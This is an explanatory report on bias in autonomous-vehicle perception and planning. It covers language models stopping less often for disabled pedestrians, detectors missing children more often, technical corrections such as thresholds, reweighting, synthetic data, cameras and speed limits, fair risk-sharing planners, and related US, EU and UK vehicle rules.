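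All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and all except GPT-4o are small, partly because a larger model is harder to run inside a car. The tests used single images and short texts, without a moving vehicle. They show that this kind of bias can occur and how to look for it, but not how often a car would act on it.

### Disabled pedestrians

The language models' most consistent bias concerned disability. All four stopped least often for pedestrians described as paralysed. Qwen-3 stopped for only 10% of them, and its stopping rates were also particularly low for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD. It stopped most often for people described as nondisabled, able-bodied or normal, or whose disability status was unclear. Those descriptions also add a detail about the pedestrian, so distraction by extra detail can't alone explain the difference.

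The word "paralysed" may create an unrealistic test, like the female "husband" in the census data. A model could treat the word as evidence that the person can't walk into the road, even though the person in the scene is trying to cross. The error would still matter, since many paralysed people use wheelchairs, but the 10% figure would be a poor guide to how the model treats disabled people in general. This wouldn't explain the low rates for people who are nonspeaking or have ADHD, since neither stops anyone from crossing a road.

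Llama-3.1 stopped for at least 99.6% of wheelchair users, who were a separate category, compared with 95% of people described as paralysed. This suggests that the choice of words can matter as much as the disability, so a tester should try several descriptions of the same person.

A car must detect a wheelchair user before it can stop for one, but evidence on how well driving systems do this is missing. Wilson and colleagues labelled only skin tone, and Li and colleagues say future datasets should include disability. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' pose test doesn't help, because it puts anyone with a clearly bent knee in the same category as people who are walking, so a seated wheelchair user would be counted in the majority group. A tester would have to collect new images, probably with disabled people's help, because wheelchair users are rare in ordinary street scenes and many disabilities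 are invisible.

### From research software to commercial vehicles

None of these studies tested a commercial self-driving car. Jie Zhang, who worked on both the detector study and the yielding benchmark, told King's College London that manufacturers don't release details of their detection software. Because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems, she said, "we can be quite sure" that their software has the same problems.

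This claim is too strong. A shared starting point makes similar bias plausible, particularly against children, whose small size makes them harder for any camera to detect. But manufacturers retrain the software on their own images, and the eight research detectors differ a great deal from one another. Two of them also looked heavily biased by skin tone in one version of the paper but not in the next, which is another reason for caution.

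A commercial vehicle's camera also takes many images a second, so the vehicle has more than one chance to detect a pedestrian. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images, and each miss were independent, it would miss the child in ten images in a row less than 0.03% of the time. Real misses are not independent, because whatever hid the child in one image probably hides the child in the next. The true rate of missing ten in a row is therefore between that figure and 44%, and it can't be measured by testing on single images.

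Many self-driving vehicles also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. Lidar could reduce a gap caused by poor lighting. It is less certain to reduce one caused by size, because a child also reflects fewer pulses than an adult at the same distance. Extra sensors don't guarantee equal treatment either. Yoldas and colleagues cite research which found that detectors combining ordinary and thermal cameras generalised poorly because their training data was unbalanced.

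For a complete vehicle, the distance at which the car first recognises a pedestrian and starts to react is a more useful measure than the miss rate. Suppose a car recognises adults at 40 metres and children at 25, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres to stop, so it stops in time for both. At 60 km/h it needs about 28 metres, so it still stops in time for an adult but hits a child.

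A tester could measure these distances on a closed track with adult, child and wheelchair-user dummies, by day and by night, without seeing the manufacturer's code. The tester should repeat each run many times and at several speeds, since a car that passes at one speed may fail at a slightly higher one.

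## Correct bias in a driving system

Developers can modify a car's outputs or repair its training data, much as a lender can, but some corrections that work for loans make no sense for driving, because a car has no record of who is in front of it and nobody benefits when it fails to detect a pedestrian. Unlike lenders, developers can also fit better sensors or make the car drive more slowly.

### Change the confidence threshold

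Separate thresholds for each group, often the most effective correction for loans, are harder to use in a car. To apply a lower confidence threshold to children, the software would have to judge that a faint shape was a child before deciding that it was a person. Suppose the ordinary threshold finds 56% of children and a lower one would find 75%. If the software recognised only 60% of children as children, it would find 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 56, or about 67% of them. It would probably do worst with small, distant children, who most need the correction. Thresholds by sex or skin tone would require the car to guess these for everyone it passed. In the EU, guesses about ethnicity could also fall under the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data.

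Software could equalize miss rates for children and adults by ignoring some of the adults it detects. Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults, so the software would have to discard about 26% of the adults it had detected to close the gap. This would be levelling down without even the excuse of scarcity, because ignoring an adult does not help any child.

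Lowering the threshold for everyone is more useful. It raises a detector's recall (its true-positive rate) but lowers its precision. Suppose a set of test images contains 1,000 adults and 100 children.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults found | 760 | 880 |
| Children found | 56 | 75 |
| False boxes | 40 | 250 |
| Recall, adults | 76% | 88% |
| Recall, children | 56% | 75% |
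| Precision | 95% | 79% |

The gap narrows from 20 points to 13, and both groups gain. But the detector draws 210 more false boxes, and each could make the car brake when no one is there. Sudden braking can hurt passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

Lowering the threshold has the same benefit in real detectors. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues lowered it from 0.75 to 0.25 for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, the miss rate fell from 51.3% to 18.9%. The gap between people standing with their legs together and everyone else fell from 15.7 points to 12.1. They published no counts of false boxes, so it is unknown how many more the lower threshold produced.

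A car could slow down gently for a low-confidence box and brake hard only if the confidence rises or the box reappears in the next few images. Developers could also lower the threshold only near schools, or only for small boxes. Neither change requires the car to estimate anyone's age, although many of the false alarms probably come from small boxes.

### Repair the training images

Input repair moves two groups' credit scores to a midpoint, but images have no useful midpoint. Averaging a picture of a child with one of an adult would produce a blur that looks like no real pedestrian. Relabelling would train the detector to ignore some real pedestrians. Developers' remaining options are to collect more images of under-represented people, give errors on them more weight, and create artificial scenes.

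Even finding out who is under-represented can be difficult. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a study of traffic signals that adapt to pedestrians, reports that widely used video datasets have no labels for children, older people or wheelchair users. *PMMA* (2026), one of the new collections starting to fill this gap, presents more than 28,000 labelled images covering nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids. The images come from video, so many probably show the same people moments apart, and the number of different people matters more for training than the number of images.

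Extra images of one group do not always help that group most. In *Age Should Not Matter* (2022), researchers added mirror images of the children in their training data. In two of three training set-ups, the detector missed as many children as before but fewer adults. The researchers conclude that a shortage of data on children does not explain the age gap, but mirrored images add too little new information to show this. In the same study, training the detector first on a larger, more varied collection, in which software had labelled the people, cut the miss rate by up to 3.9 points for children and 0.4 for adults.

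Giving some errors more weight is the driving counterpart of reweighing. Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance*, set each class's weight to one divided by its share of the labels. Pedestrians made up 21.61% of the labels and cyclists 2.46%, so an error on a cyclist counted about 8.8 times as much as one on a pedestrian. They combined the weights with resampling and altered copies of images.

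The average precision of one detector, CenterPoint, rose from 37.4% to 45.2% on one dataset. In another test, its score fell for every class compared, including from 69% to 63% for pedestrians and from 47% to 45% for cyclists. The gap between those two classes narrowed by 4 points only because the pedestrian score fell more. These classes are types of road user, so the trial can't show how the weights would affect children. When Wilson and colleagues reweighted errors by skin tone, both groups' scores improved, but most of the gap remained.

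Retraining can also narrow one gap while widening another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues retrained a small general-purpose detector on images of pedestrians and tested it at a threshold of 0.25. After retraining, the increase in miss rate caused by hiding a person's left ankle fell from 32.7 percentage points to 20.9. A developer who checked only for hidden legs would have counted this as a success, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 points to 7.9, and the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

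### Add artificial pedestrians

A simulator can produce as many wheelchair users or children as a developer wants, with perfect labels. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues gave a single digital body many different computer-generated faces and placed the resulting pedestrians in artificial street scenes. They trained a camera detector on 6,000 real images from the KITTI driving dataset, with and without the artificial images, and tested it on real images.

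| Training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 6,000 real | 88.0% |
| 6,000 real and 6,000 artificial | 91.7% |
| 3,000 real and 3,000 artificial | 45.1% |

Adding artificial images to the real ones helped, but replacing real images with artificial ones worked very poorly. The researchers did not try adding 6,000 more real images, which might have helped more. Artificial lidar data made detection worse, lowering average precision from 48.0% to 45.2% on KITTI and from 34.4% to 27.5% on another dataset. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated sensors space their points.

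They published no results by group. The method seems unlikely to help children much, because the faces cover a wide range of ages but the body stays the same, and a distant pedestrian's face fills only a few pixels.

Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues (2025), in *DiverSim*, describe a simulator that can vary people's traits, including age, ethnicity and mobility aid. So far they have used it to test a detector and have left training detectors with it for future work. In 1,000 artificial images of a crossing, an older detector, YOLOv5, found 51.3% of wheelchair users, compared with 70.9% of people with no mobility aid and 74.2% of people with white canes, so wheelchairs seem to be a specific weakness. The detector had never trained on artificial images, so its performance on real streets could be quite different.

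### Make small people easier to see

*Age Should Not Matter* identifies small apparent size as a main cause of the age gap, and its researchers found that feeding the detector larger images cut misses considerably. The height of a person in an image, in pixels, is

pixels = focal length × person's height × image height in pixels / (distance × sensor height)

Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, calculate the height of pedestrians in pixels for a thermal camera with a 14 mm lens and a sensor 8.16 mm high that records 480 rows of pixels. At 50 metres, an adult 1.75 metres tall is 28.8 pixels high and a child 1 metre tall is 16.5. Retraining can improve how a detector uses those 16 rows, but it can't add detail that the camera didn't record.

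Suppose a detector needs 28.8 pixels to recognise anyone. It would recognise the adult at 50 metres but the child only at 29. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop within 50 metres from about 83 km/h, but within 29 metres only from about 60 km/h. Limiting the car to 60 km/h would let it stop for both, without retraining the detector or identifying which pedestrians are children. Slower driving also helps protect people who are hard to recognise for other reasons, such as wheelchair users. But it makes journeys longer and can't fully protect a child who runs out from behind a parked car 10 metres away.

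Better cameras raise the safe speed.

| Camera | Adult recognised at | Child recognised at | Highest speed at which the car can stop for the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42° wide view | 50 m | 29 m | 60 km/h |
| 30° wide view, same number of pixels | 71 m | 40 m | 74 km/h |
| 42° wide view, twice the pixels in each direction | 100 m | 57 m | 90 km/h |

The narrower view cuts off the edges of the scene, where a child may be about to run into the road. Doubling the resolution avoids this but gives the computer four times as many pixels to process. In every row, the car still recognises the adult from 1.75 times as far away as the child. The distances matter more than this ratio, because once the car can stop in time for everyone, recognising adults earlier does children no harm.

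Thermal cameras detect body heat, so they work in darkness but are less useful in hot weather, when the surroundings are close to body temperature and people stand out less. They also tend to have fewer pixels than ordinary cameras. In Arbez and colleagues' equipment, the thermal images were 640 by 480 pixels, while the ordinary camera captured the same area at 1,280 by 960. A thermal camera might therefore reduce a detection gap caused by poor light but do less about one caused by a person's size. The researchers did not compare results by age or skin tone, and two of the five work for Lynred, which makes thermal cameras.

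Lidar has a similar limit. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about ten rows of pulses will hit an adult at 50 metres and about six will hit the child. But lidar can still show that something a metre tall is in the road, which is reason enough to brake whether or not the system identifies it as a child.

Higher resolution would not fix every gap. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests using only people more than 110 pixels tall, the gaps linked to posture and hidden body parts barely changed.

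### From missed images to collisions

A car receives many images of the same person, so a gap in misses per image doesn't directly measure a gap in collisions. If a detector misses 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults in each image, and the misses are independent, it misses 1.6% of children (0.4389⁵) and 0.08% of adults (0.2375⁵) in five images in a row. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a person in all five images or in none, the five-image rates are the same as the per-image rates.

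*The missing link* (2021), which proposes a way to argue that a car's detection is safe enough, explains why real misses fall between these extremes. Errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from one image to the next, but errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface are not, because the surface is the same in every image. Small size and dark clothing also persist across images.

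Suppose the detector never finds 10% of children and 2% of adults, and that its other misses are independent.

| How misses are related | Children missed five times in a row | Adults missed five times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| Some people never found | 10.7% | 2.1% |
| Fully correlated | 43.89% | 23.75% |

The detector misses children 1.8 times as often as adults in a single image, a gap of 20 percentage points. With five independent images, it misses children in all five about 22 times as often as adults, but the gap is less than 2 points. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the small gap and a critic the large ratio, so a tester should report both groups' miss rates.

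The number of consecutive misses matters because most cars track objects they have already detected. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaching a stopped vehicle loses track of it after missing it in nine images in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. In the car-following simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the car ahead above about 75% did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

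Both examples concern vehicles, but the same measure would also work for pedestrians. Developers should compare how long the car loses track of children with how long it loses track of adults, counting only people close enough to hit. They could also make the tracker keep following people for longer after the car stops detecting them. The car would then sometimes brake for somebody who had already left the road, and the change wouldn't help a person the car has never detected.

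Even these figures would not be enough to predict the number of collisions, which also depends on how often each group is in the road, how fast the car is going and whether another sensor detects the person.

### Share the risk between road users

Once a car has detected the people around it, its planning software chooses a path, which determines how much risk each of them faces. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that tries to share this risk fairly. It generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each one as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others are available, and picks the remaining path with the lowest cost function value.

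The cost function includes the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Suppose a car overtaking a cyclist has two options, whose risks are measured in arbitrary units.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Leave more room, nearer to oncoming traffic | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 |

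A planner that minimized only the average risk would pass close to the cyclist. If it gave the average and the difference equal weight, the costs would be 13 and 6.5, so it would leave more room. Minimizing only the difference would be dangerous, because the planner would choose a path with risks of 9 and 9 over one with risks of 1 and 2. Including the average guards against this levelling down.

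The planner estimates harm from factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, and deliberately leaves out age and gender. This prevents it from giving one person's life more weight than another's, but it makes the planner underestimate the danger to a frail pedestrian, whom the same impact would hurt more. The planner also gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. A child who runs into the road could therefore count for less than an adult waiting at the kerb, which is hard to defend. The planner considers only the road users it has detected, so fair planning can't correct for bias in detection.

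Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver with the car in their blind spot has no warning of what it will do next, so the same manoeuvre can be riskier for that driver than for the car. Their planner estimates the risk from both sides and minimises the average. They compared it with a planner that minimised only the car's own risk, in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, in merging lanes and on a motorway.

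The car's own risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7%, while the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A third version, which considered only other people's risk, produced the highest total risk because it put the car in so much danger. These results are encouraging, but the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. The researchers also set by hand how well others could predict the car's movements, and they did not compare people by age, sex or disability.

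The language models in the yielding benchmark treated pedestrians differently because of words such as "paralysed". A planner that receives only positions, speeds and sizes can't do this. Developers who use a language model for planning could remove such descriptions from its input. This is harder with a model that works directly from images, since the image may reveal the same information.

Even small differences in planning matter when a whole fleet shares them. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu argued in *Irresponsibilities, inequalities and injustice for autonomous vehicles* (2017) that the usual focus on single crashes overlooks how decisions that each look reasonable can add up to structural discrimination.

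Suppose a planner raises one group's risk of being hit from 1.0 to 1.1 in every 10 million encounters. A car that encounters 10,000 members of the group each year would cause one extra collision in 10,000 years, which nobody could detect from its records. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would cause ten extra collisions a year, so a manufacturer or regulator has to pool records from the whole fleet to detect the bias. Human drivers share biases too, but to a lesser degree than cars running identical software. However, a single software update can correct every car.

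Lim and Taeihagh warn that commercial incentives may work against fair planning. Buyers have a reason to prefer cars that protect passengers first, so a manufacturer whose cars spread risk more evenly could lose sales unless its competitors have to do the same.

### What vehicle rules require

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, already includes a test in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. That test takes place in daylight, and the tests in darkness use adult dummies. The standard has no test with a wheelchair user. It gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Its requirement to avoid a collision at about 100 km/h applies to braking for other vehicles, although Arbez and colleagues cite it as if it covered pedestrians.

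In the European Union, new cars must have emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists. Euro NCAP, an independent car safety rating programme whose ratings are not legally required but influence buyers, also tests cars with a child dummy that runs out from behind parked cars. This test measures whether the whole car stops in time, but one dummy in a few set situations can't represent the variety of real children.

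Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids a car's software from weighing lives by personal characteristics when the car can't avoid endangering someone's life. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban and also forbids giving the people inside the vehicle priority over those outside. These rules prohibit a manufacturer from programming a car to spare the young at the expense of the old. They don't address a detector that unintentionally misses children more often than adults, because it isn't programmed to weigh lives.

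Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Neither aim explicitly requires separate figures for each group. Suppose human drivers would kill 90 adult and 10 child pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 40 adults and 15 children. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 55, but child deaths would rise by half, and a regulator would need figures by age to notice the rise.

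The EU AI Act's duty to check high-risk systems for bias does not apply directly to systems covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Until it writes such rules, the Act itself does not require a car manufacturer to check whether its training images include enough children.
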